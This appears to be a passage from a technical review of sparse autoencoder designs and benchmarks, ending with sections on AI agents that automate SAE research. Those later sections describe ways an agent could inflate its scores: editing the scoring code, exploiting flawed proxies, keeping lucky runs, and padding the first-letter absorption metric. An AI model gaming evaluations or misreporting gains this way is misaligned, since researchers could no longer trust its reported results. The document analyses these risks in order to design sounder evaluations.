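A test of this used toy data with one parent feature, present in 25% of inputs, and three children, each present in 15% of the inputs that contained the parent. The inner level had a single latent. A very large inner weight led to hedging and a weight of 0 led to absorption, while a weight of 0.25 gave almost perfect latents.

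On Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues used five levels, from 128 to 32,768 latents, and made each level's weight a fixed multiple of the next larger level's. A multiple of about 0.75 worked best, giving weights of roughly 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1. Over ten training runs per setting, this weighting beat both the standard Matryoshka SAE and the ordinary SAE on probing and splitting, and absorption stayed low. However, larger weights on the smaller levels did better on one test of removing misleading correlations, and they could not explain why.

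They also show that no single weight can balance every parent and child, and suggest learning a separate weight for each latent. The balanced version probably reconstructs better than the standard one, because the full dictionary's error makes up about a third of the total weight instead of a fifth. But an agent that could tune the weights to improve the frontier score would have a reason to keep lowering the inner ones until it had an ordinary SAE.

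### Keeping latents' directions apart

An absorbing latent contains the general latent's direction, so the two decoder directions are similar. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, penalized this similarity directly. For each latent $i$, they found the most similar direction within a group $C(i)$ of latents and added this term to the loss, with a weight of 0.25:

$$\mathcal{L}_{orth} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \Bigl( \max_{j \in C(i),\, j \neq i} \cos(d_i, d_j) \Bigr)^2$$

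If "short" has fully absorbed "starts with S" and both features have strength 1, the cosine between the two latents is 0.71, so each latent adds about 0.5 to the sum. Without absorption, two latents with perpendicular directions add nothing.

Comparing all pairs of 65,536 latents would take about two billion comparisons per step. Korznikov and colleagues instead divide the latents at random into eight groups at every step and compare only within groups. Any two latents thus meet about once in eight steps. The penalty added 4% to 11% to the training time, compared with 15% for a Matryoshka SAE in the same tests. (Bussmann and colleagues put the Matryoshka overhead at about 50%.)

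At layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 70 and equal widths, OrtSAE's penalty cut absorption from BatchTopK's 0.220 to 0.095. Explained variance fell from 0.843 to 0.836, or about 4% more error. The Matryoshka SAE had much less absorption, at 0.015, but its explained variance was 0.811, or 20% more error than BatchTopK. On Llama 3 8B, OrtSAE had 3% more error than BatchTopK, and the Matryoshka SAE again had 20% more.

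Korznikov and colleagues also report less composition in OrtSAE, where a meta-SAE explained only 34% of the variance in decoder directions, compared with 49% for BatchTopK. This is weaker evidence, because nearly perpendicular directions share few parts for a meta-SAE to find, whether or not they are meaningful, and the penalty had reduced the similarity between directions to nearly that of random ones. Individual examples are more convincing. One BatchTopK latent fired only on "Queen", and its direction was almost exactly the sum of the directions of two OrtSAE latents, one for "Queen" and one for royal titles in general.

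The penalty could also push latents away from the correct directions if the model represents related concepts with similar directions. In later tests by Jin and colleagues, 4.6% of OrtSAE's latents were dead, compared with 0.06% of BatchTopK's.

How much worse these architectures reconstruct depends heavily on the measure. Korznikov and colleagues also recorded how much each SAE at layer 12 worsened Gemma's text predictions. At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE's increase in loss was 15% larger than BatchTopK's. At an L0 of 70, BatchTopK raised the loss by 0.0779, OrtSAE by 0.0786 and the Matryoshka SAE by 0.0788, a difference of about 1%. An architecture with clearly higher squared error can therefore look about as good as BatchTopK when researchers report only the effect on the model's predictions.

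### Tree SAEs

Cao and colleagues built the hierarchy into the encoder. Their tree SAE arranges its latents in two or four layers and assigns each latent a parent in an earlier layer or at the root. Latents attached to the root can fire freely, but any other latent can fire only if its parent fires. This rules out full absorption between a parent and its own children, though partial absorption can still occur because the parent only has to fire at some value above zero. The constraint also places no limit on latents in other branches.

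The firing rule alone can link unrelated concepts. In one case, a latent for times such as "today" and "morning" had a child that fired on "Republican" and "Democrat", where the parent was only weakly active. Cao and colleagues therefore also use a Matryoshka-like loss, which requires each layer, together with all earlier layers, to reconstruct the activation. Parent and child must then both help reconstruct the child's concept.

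A child whose parent rarely fires gets little training. The procedure therefore regularly moves dead children to parents with a large accumulated error, and halfway through training it attaches the remaining dead latents to the root. The finished SAEs still had many more dead latents than other designs.

On GPT-2, tree SAEs had much less absorption and splitting than TopK SAEs, about as little as Matryoshka SAEs. They also reconstructed better than both. Cao and colleagues plot these results but don't list the values. All the designs had 24,576 latents, and each comparison used the same L0, summed across layers, at values from 32 to 80.

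A tree SAE can do better at equal L0 and width because its firing rule makes the encoder more flexible. In an ordinary SAE, whether a latent fires depends on one weighted sum, while in a tree SAE it can also depend on the parent. But the TopK and Matryoshka SAEs used the auxiliary loss for all their latents, while the tree SAE used it only for its first layer. Cao and colleagues say that this choice improved the tree SAE's reconstruction but produced more dead latents. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the difference in auxiliary loss rather than the tree.

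A more flexible encoder doesn't always give cleaner latents. Matching pursuit SAEs, the subject of *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), also aim to capture hierarchies, but they had more absorption than plain TopK SAEs in Cao and colleagues' tests. *SynthSAEBench* attributes their good reconstruction to the way they exploit noise from overlapping features.

### Penalizing similar latents across a batch

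The regularizer of Jin and colleagues, C²R, applies to a whole batch rather than to each input separately. For each latent, it finds the latent $j$ with the most similar decoder direction and adds

$$\cos(d_i, d_j)^2 \,\bigl(\lVert z_i \rVert + \lVert z_j \rVert\bigr)$$

where $\lVert z_i \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of latent $i$'s squared values over the batch. Negative cosines count as zero.

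Take a batch of 1,000 tokens with a parent feature on 250 of them and a child feature on 50 of those, both at strength 1:

| | Clean latents | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| General latent | 250 tokens at 1 | 200 tokens at 1 |
| Specific latent | 50 tokens at 1 | 50 tokens at 1.41 |
| Sum of all values (L1) | 300 | 271 |
| $\lVert z_1 \rVert + \lVert z_2 \rVert$ | 22.9 | 24.1 |
| Squared cosine | 0 | 0.5 |
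| C²R penalty for the pair | 0 | 12.1 |

The L1 penalty favors absorption, and C²R reverses that preference. However, the sum of the norms hardly changes, and is lowest (22.4) when the specific latent takes over one third of the parent. Jin and colleagues' guarantee covers only absorption above such a threshold, which 88% of the absorbing pairs in their SAEs exceeded. In this example, nearly all the pressure toward clean latents comes from the cosine, as in OrtSAE. The main difference from OrtSAE is that C²R penalizes similar directions more when the latents fire often or strongly.

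Jin and colleagues report that C²R reduces absorption while preserving reconstruction. Over five training runs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, all with 65,536 latents and $k = 100$, the absorption rate was 0.191 for BatchTopK, 0.082 for OrtSAE and 0.066 for C²R. The paper describes C²R as the best on absorption, but the Matryoshka SAE had a lower rate, at 0.036. C²R's reconstructions preserved the model's predictions about as well as BatchTopK's, with scores of 0.9628 and 0.9621 (1 is perfect), a difference within the margin of error.

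The comparison was therefore fair in L0 and width, but the claim is based on the model's predictions. Jin and colleagues don't report squared error or explained variance, which is where OrtSAE did worse. They also chose the largest penalty strength that did not hurt reconstruction. Doubling it lowered absorption further, from 0.059 to 0.043, but also lowered the prediction score from 0.963 to 0.952. On Qwen3-8B, even the chosen strength lowered the score slightly, from 0.9889 without C²R to 0.9874 with it.

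### Which repairs would survive

The table compares each repair with BatchTopK, or with TopK for the tree SAE. Since the models, layers and L0 differ, the absorption rates are comparable only within a row.

| Repair | Test | Defect addressed | Change in the defect | Change in reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12, L0 40 | absorption, splitting | absorption 0.49 → 0.05; latents per letter 3 → 1 | explained variance 0.72 → 0.70 |
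| Matryoshka | Gemma 2 2B, layer 20, L0 70 | absorption | 0.220 → 0.015 | explained variance 0.843 → 0.811 |
| OrtSAE | Gemma 2 2B, layer 20, L0 70 | absorption, composition | absorption 0.220 → 0.095 | explained variance 0.843 → 0.836 |
| Tree SAE | GPT-2, layer 5, L0 32 to 80 | absorption, splitting | both lower (plots only) | better (plots only) |
| C²R | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12, L0 100 | absorption, splitting | absorption 0.191 → 0.066 | prediction score 0.9621 → 0.9628; squared error not reported |

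An agent that maximizes explained variance at a fixed L0 and width would reject Matryoshka SAEs and OrtSAE, even though OrtSAE removes more than half of the absorption with 4% more error. It would choose the tree SAE over TopK if the GPT-2 result holds elsewhere, but it would prefer matching pursuit to both, even though matching pursuit has the most absorption of the three. It might also reject C²R, but we can't tell because the squared error wasn't reported. If the agent were scored on the model's predictions instead, most differences at an L0 of 70 or more would be so small that chance could decide which architectures it kept.

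## Other quality measures as additions to the reward

If the frontier score penalizes designs with cleaner latents, the natural remedy is to also reward other signs of quality. Several automatic measures exist, but few are reliable enough to optimize.

### The eight measures in SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because most papers on new SAE designs reported little beyond the frontier. It scores an SAE in eight ways:

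| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | whether the language model still predicts text well from the reconstruction |
| Auto-interpretability | whether a written explanation of a latent predicts where it fires |
| k-sparse probing | whether one or a few latents suffice to detect a known concept |
| Absorption | how much of a first-letter feature sits in latents other than its main ones |
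| RAVEL | whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city or person and leave the others alone |
| Unlearning | whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of dangerous biology but not of other subjects |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | whether zeroing a few latents stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | whether zeroing the latents for one class harms only that class's classifier |

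The researchers trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and found that a better tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction did not reliably lead to better results on other quality measures. At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK recovered the most loss and Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth. Yet at L0 values from 40 to 200, Matryoshka SAEs scored best on absorption, RAVEL, probing, SCR and TPP. ReLU SAEs recovered the least loss, but at an L0 above 200 they scored best on probing with a single latent.

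Some of the measures would reinforce the frontier score instead of correcting it. Auto-interpretability and loss recovered both rose with width, while absorption and SCR got worse in most designs. An agent rewarded for both reconstruction and auto-interpretability would therefore have two reasons to widen its dictionary.

Karvonen and colleagues advise against merging the measures into one score, because the measures differ in scale and noise, and any weighting would be arbitrary. An agent still needs a rule for deciding which of two SAEs is better. If the rule is a weighted sum, we should expect the agent to work on whichever measure is easiest to raise.

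### Five requirements, and the noise in a single score

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six measures from SAEBench, a benchmark Chanin had helped to write. The audit leaves out absorption, which diagnoses one defect, and unlearning, which needs chat models. It adds sae-probes, a newer version of k-sparse probing that uses 113 data sets instead of 5. According to the audit, a good measure should meet five requirements:

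- It follows the SAE's true quality, where that is known.
- It improves as training proceeds.
- It gives nearly the same score when someone repeats it on the same SAE with another random seed.
- It separates different SAEs by much more than its own jitter from one checkpoint to the next.
- It ranks SAEs the same way under settings that shouldn't matter.

To test the third requirement, Chanin scored one Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents five times on each measure, changing only the seed of the evaluation:

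| Measure | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| k-sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| k-sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents zeroed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents zeroed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

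The last column shows the gap that two equally good SAEs, each scored once, would exceed by chance less than 5% of the time. For TPP with 50 latents, that gap is almost as large as the score itself.

Some published differences are smaller than these thresholds. For example, the fully trained SAE of Korznikov and colleagues beat the one with a frozen random decoder by 0.029 on single-latent probing. They averaged three training runs, which lowers the threshold, but a difference of that size in a single comparison would not show which SAE is better.

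### Two measures that get worse with training

SCR starts from a deliberately biased classifier. Suppose all the professors in the training texts are men and all the nurses are women. A classifier that learns to tell the professions apart will also learn to use gender. The procedure zeroes the latents most associated with gender and tests the classifier on balanced texts. The score is the accuracy this restores, as a fraction of the accuracy lost to the bias. If the biased classifier gets 65% right, an unbiased one gets 95%, and zeroing the latents brings the biased one to 77%, the score is 12/30 = 0.4.

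Chanin tracked SCR and TPP while training two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each. SCR fell during training with 500 latents zeroed. With 10 zeroed, it still fell for the two BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. TPP rose in all four SAEs with 10 latents zeroed and fell in all four with 50 or more zeroed. An agent rewarded on either measure at a setting where it falls during training could raise its score by stopping training early.

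One possible reason is that a better SAE concentrates a concept in fewer latents. If two latents represent gender, zeroing the 50 most associated with it also removes 48 that mainly carry other information. A worse SAE that spreads gender over 50 latents would lose less of this other information.

In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues had already reported the odd result that SAEs trained on a random version of Pythia-1B get higher TPP scores than SAEs trained on the real model. They warn that the scores are hard to compare because classifiers trained on the random model are much less accurate to begin with.

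### Telling similar SAEs apart

An agent that improves an SAE in small steps has to compare nearly identical versions. Chanin imitated this with four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many inner levels, from one to four, were randomly sampled at each training step. Each version was trained three times with different seeds. For each of 34 scores, Chanin calculated how much of the variation came from the version, from the training seed, and from changes between checkpoints.

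The version accounted for more than 20% of the variation in only seven of the 34 scores. If a score were pure noise, it would exceed 20% less than once in a thousand times. One of the seven is the share of live latents, and three are near-duplicate measures of reconstruction accuracy. The other three are RAVEL, sae-probes with one latent, and sae-probes with five latents. For single-latent probing on the original five data sets, the training seed accounted for 71% of the variation and the version for 5%.

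The measures also ranked the SAEs in different orders. The average rank correlation between measures (1 means the same order, 0 no relation) was 0.44 on the four very different SAEs from the longer runs and 0.08 on the four similar ones. Probing with one latent and probing with ten ranked the similar SAEs in partly opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.4.

### Data with known features

None of these tests can show whether a measure follows true quality, because nobody knows the true features of a language model. For that, Chanin used *SynthSAEBench*, a synthetic benchmark from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. Its data contain 16,384 features, each a direction in 768 dimensions. Of these, 10,880 form 128 trees, in which every feature above the bottom level has four children. A program generates each activation as follows:

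1. It draws a random number for every feature, with some correlation between features, and switches on those whose number exceeds a threshold. The thresholds make some features much more common than others.
2. It switches off every feature whose parent is off, and leaves at most one child on under each parent.
3. It gives each remaining feature a strength, which for a child also depends on the strength of its parent.
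4. It multiplies each direction by its strength and adds them all up, along with a constant.

An average activation contains 34 features. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the total number of features, because SAEs for language models presumably also have fewer latents than the model has features. Because the SAE is too narrow, the benchmark tests for hedging as well as absorption.

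Two measures compare the SAE with the true features. F1 measures how well the latents' firing matches that of the true features. Each latent counts as a detector for the true feature closest to its decoder direction, and the score is the average F1 over all latents. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how well the latents' decoder directions match the true features. Each latent is paired with a different true feature so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible, and the score is the average over the pairs.

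The earlier example of full absorption shows the difference. The parent occurred in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%. The general latent matches the parent's direction exactly but doesn't fire on a fifth of the inputs that contain the parent, so its F1 is 0.89. The specific latent fires on the right inputs, but its direction is an equal mix of the parent's and the child's, so its cosine with the child is 0.71. Averaged over the two latents, F1 is 0.94 and MCC is 0.85.

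Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1 and MCC on the benchmark, despite poor reconstruction. Their F1 peaked at about 0.88, while simple classifiers trained with labels on the same activations averaged 0.974. Matching pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but have poor latents. When the researchers represented the features in fewer dimensions, which made them overlap more, these SAEs' reconstruction improved while their latents got worse.

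### Which measures follow the truth

Chanin built versions of probing, SCR and TPP for this data, with tasks such as detecting whether feature 1,347 is present, and applied them to 35 SAEs of five designs. Auto-interpretability and RAVEL need real text, so they can't be tested this way. The table gives rank correlations with the two true measures:

| Measure | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
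|---|---|---|
| Probing for single features, 16 latents | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Probing for combinations of features, 16 latents | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| SCR, 10 latents zeroed | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, 500 latents zeroed | −0.64 | −0.42 |
| TPP, 10 latents zeroed | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 latents zeroed | +0.60 | −0.49 |

Probing scores track MCC fairly well but F1 poorly. A probe learns its own threshold for each latent, so firing weakly on many wrong inputs barely lowers a latent's score. Probing scores for single features also saturate. Almost every SAE scored above 0.99, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

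Chanin also built a perfect SAE, whose latents were the 4,096 most common true features and fired at the right strengths. Even with only 10 latents zeroed, SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. An agent optimizing for SCR would therefore have a reason to abandon the perfect dictionary. SCR also depends on details of the data. Its correlation with MCC ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 across three variants of the benchmark, but these figures are rough because each variant had only five trained SAEs.

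Chanin advises against using SCR and TPP at all. This weakens part of the case for Matryoshka SAEs, since two of their five wins in SAEBench were on these measures.

### Steady measures and valid ones

Reconstruction error (MSE) is the steadiest measure in the audit. Across the four different SAEs, MSE varied 14 times as much between SAEs as between checkpoints. This ratio was between 5 and 7 for sae-probes, 2.6 for RAVEL and 1.8 for auto-interpretability. The four similar Matryoshka SAEs also ranked in the same order by MSE with every training seed.

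But that order ran from the fewest inner levels to the most. An SAE with fewer inner levels is closer to an ordinary one and reconstructs better. Rewarding low MSE would therefore steadily lead an agent away from the nesting that protects against absorption. On sae-probes with five latents, SAEs with two inner levels consistently scored better than those with one.

An agent can reduce a measure's noise by averaging, but this does not remove a consistent bias toward the wrong dictionary. A noisy measure without that bias is therefore better in principle, though averaging it can take a lot of compute. Repeating an evaluation takes minutes, but averaging over training seeds requires training new SAEs, and each of the small Matryoshka runs took about three hours on an H100 GPU.

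Noise is also a bigger problem when an agent tries many SAEs. Suppose it trains 100 equally good ones and keeps the one with the highest single-latent probing score. With a standard deviation of 0.009, evaluation noise alone will put the winner's score about 0.02 above its true value. The agent would report an improvement that isn't real, and might base its next experiments on it.

A measure can have low noise and still depend on only part of the SAE. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that every latent added the wrong direction. The scores on probing, sae-probes and auto-interpretability did not change beyond noise, because these measures use only the encoder. The RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. A reward made only of probing and auto-interpretability would therefore not constrain the decoder. Adding reconstruction error constrains it, but also brings back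 the incentives for absorption and mixing.

### Why Matryoshka SAEs lead on one data set and fail on another

In the synthetic test of Korznikov and colleagues, Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7–9% of the features. The two data sets differ in almost every respect:

| | Korznikov and colleagues | *SynthSAEBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 3,200 in 100 dimensions | 16,384 in 768 dimensions |
| Active per input | 20 | 34 |
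| Relations between features | none | trees and correlations |
| Latents | 3,200 | 4,096 |
| Cosine with the most similar other feature | about 0.35 | about 0.15 |

The 0.35 is an estimate for random directions. When all features are independent, the inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE have nothing general to learn. The heavier overlap makes the features harder for any SAE design to tell apart.

The feature trees in *SynthSAEBench* may also favor Matryoshka SAEs. Together, the trees have 128 features at the top level, 512 on the next and 2,048 on the one after that. The nested dictionaries in the paper's Matryoshka SAEs have 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents, so the smallest has exactly one latent for each tree. In a real model, the dictionary sizes would not match the feature counts this closely. Matryoshka SAEs still led when the researchers used deeper trees with two children per feature,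 so the match can't fully explain their advantage.

The data can't be the whole explanation either. When Korznikov and colleagues used *SynthSAEBench*, Matryoshka SAEs still came last, even though they beat BatchTopK in the original paper. The most likely cause is a difference in training. Korznikov and colleagues kept the settings from their own data, while in the original paper each nested dictionary had its own auxiliary loss. The SAEs may also have had different widths. TopK reached an average similarity of 0.825 with the true features, but 4,096 latents can't average much above 0.5 over 16,384 nearly perpendicular features, so either the SAEs were wider or the average was taken over latents instead of features.

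An agent that tries a new design with settings tuned for an old one could easily draw the wrong conclusion, because a poor score may only mean that the settings don't fit the new design.

### Transfer to real models

*SynthSAEBench* makes two arguments that its results carry over to language models. First, the data are a best case because every feature is a single direction, as the method assumes, so a design that fails on them is unlikely to work on a real model. Second, the benchmark reproduces patterns known from real SAEs. For example, Matryoshka SAEs have good latents but poor reconstruction, matching pursuit SAEs show the reverse, and BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs perform about equally.

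The first argument supports rejecting designs more than accepting them, and an agent looking for the best design needs to do both. Even a rejection could be wrong, since a design made for feature manifolds could do badly on data that contain none. The second argument is better evidence, but the researchers already knew these patterns when they published the benchmark. Correctly predicting how a new design will do on a language model would be a stronger test.

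The ranking also depends on settings that nobody knows for real models. When the researchers made the strengths of features vary much more, plain L1 SAEs had the highest MCC of all designs. Rankings can also differ between real models. Matryoshka SAEs had an advantage on SCR in Gemma 2 2B but not in Pythia-160M.

### What would survive direct optimization

A measure can be informative about SAEs that weren't trained on it but stop being informative once an agent optimizes for it. The claims below about four candidate measures are inferences from how the measures work.

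The absorption rate in SAEBench tests only first letters, so an agent could improve its score by fixing absorption for those alone. It could use labels to train one latent for each letter, and these 26 latents would take up 0.04% of a dictionary with 65,536 latents. The formula also counts no absorption when a letter's main latents add at least as much of the letter's direction as the activation contains. The agent could therefore remove absorption from the score by making those latents fire too strongly, which would make reconstruction slightly worse. The measure would be harder to game if the agent were scored on hierarchies it had not seen, such as countries and continents.

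If added to the reward, decoder cosine similarity would probably stop being useful faster than the other measures. An agent could lower it at any L0 by using a penalty like OrtSAE's to push the decoder directions apart, and we could then no longer tell from the similarity whether L0 was too low.

Randomized baselines are useful for judging a measure but add little to a reward. If the baseline's score is fixed, subtracting it from every SAE's score doesn't change which SAE scores highest. If the agent trains the baseline, the agent can widen the gap between the two scores by choosing settings that lower the baseline's score.

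F1 against true features is the hardest of the four measures to raise without real improvement, but a dictionary full of copies of a few easy features could get a high F1, because several latents may count as detectors for the same feature. MCC would reveal the copies, because it pairs each latent with a different feature, and *SynthSAEBench* also reports how many distinct features the latents match. An agent could still fit its design to the generator, for example by building in four children per parent. Drawing new directions, tree shapes and frequencies for the final evaluation would make this harder. Even without such exploits, a high F1 is evidence only about the training method, because F1 can be computed only on synthetic data. The dictionary that the method produces for a real model could still be wrong.

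## AI agents that optimize sparse autoencoder scores

An agent can raise an SAE's score without improving its latents in three ways. It can honestly optimize a flawed score, for example by mixing correlated features because that lowers the reconstruction error. It can try many equally good SAEs and keep the one that happened to score highest. Or it can deliberately game the evaluation, for example by editing the code that computes the score. A better-designed score or more measurements won't prevent that kind of tampering.

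In work from 2026, agents optimized SAEs for reconstruction at a fixed L0, and a study of a related task shows how luck inflates such results. The documented cases of deliberate gaming from that year come from other kinds of research.

### An agent rewarded for finding true features

*Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (Chanin, 2026) describes a March 2026 experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to improve SAEs on *SynthSAEBench*. Claude had to raise F1 and the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) rather than a frontier score. Both metrics compare the latents with the known features of the synthetic data, so the experiment shows what an agent can do when the score measures what we want, at least on that data.

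Claude worked in a loop of "research sprints". In each one it picked an idea, wrote the code, trained SAEs and wrote a report. Its instructions were in a single text file, and Chanin steered it by adding or removing ideas there. Training one SAE took about 20 minutes on one GPU.

The best design in the original benchmark paper, a Matryoshka SAE, had an F1 of 0.88 and an MCC of 0.78. By the next morning, Claude had raised F1 to 0.95. Within another day, with occasional input from Chanin, Claude had raised F1 to 0.97, about the same as that of classifiers trained with labels, and MCC to 0.84.

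The remaining gap in MCC is smaller than it looks. Chanin gave a decoder with 4,096 latents the true feature activations, trained only its directions, and got an MCC of about 0.87. Claude had closed about two thirds of the gap to that figure. The decoder probably falls short of 1 because of hedging, since about 12,000 features in the data have no latent.

Five changes produced the improvement:

| Change | What it does | Where the idea came from |
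|---|---|---|
| LISTA encoder | corrects the latents' values once before the final selection | Claude, from a 2010 paper |
| TERM loss | gives more weight to inputs with a large error | Claude, from a paper on specialized SAEs |
| Falling $k$ | starts training with more active latents and reduces them to the target | an option in Chanin's code, which Claude tried unprompted |
| Detached inner levels | stops the smaller Matryoshka dictionaries from learning from the errors of the intermediate ones | an option in Chanin's code, with a hint from Chanin |
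| Sorting by frequency | puts the latents that fire most often into the smallest Matryoshka dictionary | Chanin |

Two of the five ideas were Claude's own, and Chanin describes the improvement from TERM as very minor. The LISTA encoder most impressed Chanin, who had never heard of the algorithm. A commenter replied that SAE researchers were already looking at such older methods in 2024. Claude's contribution was to find a published algorithm, adapt it to Matryoshka SAEs and test it.

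### How the correction works, and where it goes wrong

An ordinary SAE computes all its latents' values in one step. If two latents have overlapping directions, both respond to the same part of the activation, and the reconstruction counts that part twice. Claude's encoder looks at what the first reconstruction got wrong and feeds 30% of that error back through the encoder:

$$h_1 = h_0 + 0.3\,W_{enc}\,(x - \hat{x}_0)$$

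Here $h_0$ contains the latents' values before BatchTopK selects the active ones, and $\hat{x}_0$ is the reconstruction from that first selection. BatchTopK then selects again, this time from $h_1$.

In the two-dimensional example from the beginning, with $k = 2$, latents $b$ and $c$ fire at 4.5 and 5.4 and reconstruct (3, 4.5) as (3.24, 8.82), with a squared error of 18.7. The correction lowers the two activations to 3.2 and 4.3, which cuts the error to 4.8.

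When Chanin and Claude used more than three corrections, explained variance rose but the latents tracked the true features less well. The same thing happened when the SAE could learn the size of the correction or use separate encoder weights for each one. Chanin suspects that such an encoder exploits correlations between features and noise from their overlap.

This matters more for the frontier than the gain in F1 does. The earlier experiment with a hand-built SAE had already shown that a correct dictionary can reconstruct less accurately than a mixed one. Here the conflict arose among the encoders an agent was choosing from. An agent rewarded for explained variance would have kept the changes that Claude dropped.

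In Chanin's published pseudocode, a second correction subtracts the new reconstruction from the previous error, whereas LISTA subtracts it from the activation. If the real code matches the pseudocode, this difference may explain some of the damage from repeated corrections.

### Agents rewarded on the frontier

In *The Agentic Scientist*, Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) gave agents a frontier score. In their system, built at Sakana AI, coding agents propose ideas, run experiments and write a paper about the results. They tested it on five research tasks with 14 combinations of language model and agent software. One task was to improve a TopK SAE with 4,096 latents on activations from Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, at L0 targets of 32 and 128. Each run could investigate 20 ideas.

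For each language model and L0 target, the evaluation compared the agent's reconstruction error $E_{agent}$ with $E_{ref}$, the lower of the errors from a TopK and a BatchTopK SAE trained on the same data. The score was

$$\min_{\text{models}}\;\operatorname*{mean}_{L0\ \text{targets}}\;\ln\frac{E_{ref}}{E_{agent}}$$

An agent that matches the reference everywhere scores 0, and one that halves the reference's error everywhere scores 0.69. Taking the minimum prevents an agent from getting a high score by doing well on one language model and badly on the other.

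While raising the score, the agent had to keep L0 no more than 5% above its target, at least 5% of the latents in use, and loss recovered no more than 0.02 below the better reference. None of these conditions concerns what the latents mean. The task did not include absorption, auto-interpretability or RAVEL, and it used probing and TPP only in the final evaluation, after the agent had chosen its design.

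Lange and colleagues highlight one SAE run, by Claude Opus 5 in an agent framework called Pi. Its SAE had 28.8% to 53.8% less error than the references. It differs from Claude's earlier SAE in a telling way:

| | Chanin's experiment | Highlighted run of Lange and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | F1 and MCC against true features | reconstruction error at fixed L0 |
| Data | synthetic | activations of two language models |
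| Final encoder | one correction of fixed size | two rounds of residual pursuit, then four learned refinement steps |
| Main result | F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 | error down by 28.8–53.8% |

In residual pursuit, the encoder picks some latents, subtracts what they reconstruct, and picks more for the remainder. Matching pursuit SAEs work similarly, and on synthetic data they reconstructed well but learned poor latents. The four learned refinement steps also resemble the repeated corrections that made Claude's latents worse in Chanin's experiment. The agent moved toward the kind of encoder we would expect its reward to favor.

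It is still unclear whether its latents are worse. The TPP score fell, and Lange and colleagues conclude that the lower error does not establish better interpretability. But Chanin found in an audit that TPP is too unreliable to use, so the drop is weak evidence of harm. The comparison with Chanin's experiment is also uncontrolled, because the data and the Claude models differed. A cleaner test would run the same agent twice on *SynthSAEBench*, once rewarded for F1 and once for low error, and compare the two resulting dictionaries with the true features.

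The agent's SAE also took about 40 times as long to train as the reference SAEs, and the score didn't penalize training time. The final evaluation allowed up to 600 seconds per SAE, so if the agent's SAE stayed within that limit, the references took at most about 15 seconds each.

The repairs for absorption, OrtSAE and Matryoshka SAEs, would do badly on this score. If their extra error were the same as on a larger dictionary, OrtSAE would score about −0.04 and a Matryoshka SAE about −0.18. The system replaces an agent's best program only when a new one scores strictly higher, so an agent that added either repair to BatchTopK would discard it.

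Lange and colleagues had a language model review the finished papers, and its reviews did not correct for this. On four of the five tasks, including the SAE task, runs with better final performance tended to get better reviews.

No published study has trained an agent by reinforcement learning on the frontier. In both experiments the language model's weights stayed fixed, and only the programs it wrote changed. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) describes a related setup in which each edit to a training program is an action and the reward is how well the resulting language model predicts text. That reward is close to the goal of pretraining, whereas reconstruction error is only a proxy for dictionary quality. Reinforcement learning on the frontier could make an agent favor encoders like the one above even on tasks with a different goal, but nobody has tested this.

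### How much luck can add

The earlier example of an agent choosing among 100 equally good SAEs extends to other numbers of tries. If the agent measures each SAE once and the noise is normally distributed, the winner's expected lead over its true value is:

| SAEs tried | Lead in standard deviations | Lead if the noise is 0.009 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.014 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 0.017 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.023 |
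| 2,500 | 3.5 | 0.031 |

The noise figure of 0.009 is the audit's value for probing with a single latent. The lead grows slowly, but it can easily exceed the real difference between two designs. Measuring every SAE four times would halve the lead.

A commenter on Chanin's post suspected that many reported gains from automated research are noise, since agents can try far more ideas than people can. In one automated research run by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the last improvement was a change of random seed.

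The commenter had seen the problem while working on *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the best programs found so far, to design probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs. The error on the data used for selection dropped sharply early on, which the researchers attribute to "climbing randomness", meaning that some random seeds happened to suit the particular score.

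They could tell because they had kept separate test data. The final probe also had a lower error there than the design AlphaEvolve started from, 2.53% against 3.53%, but it improved by less than on the selection data. To reduce the noise, they changed the evaluation to train each design with several seeds.

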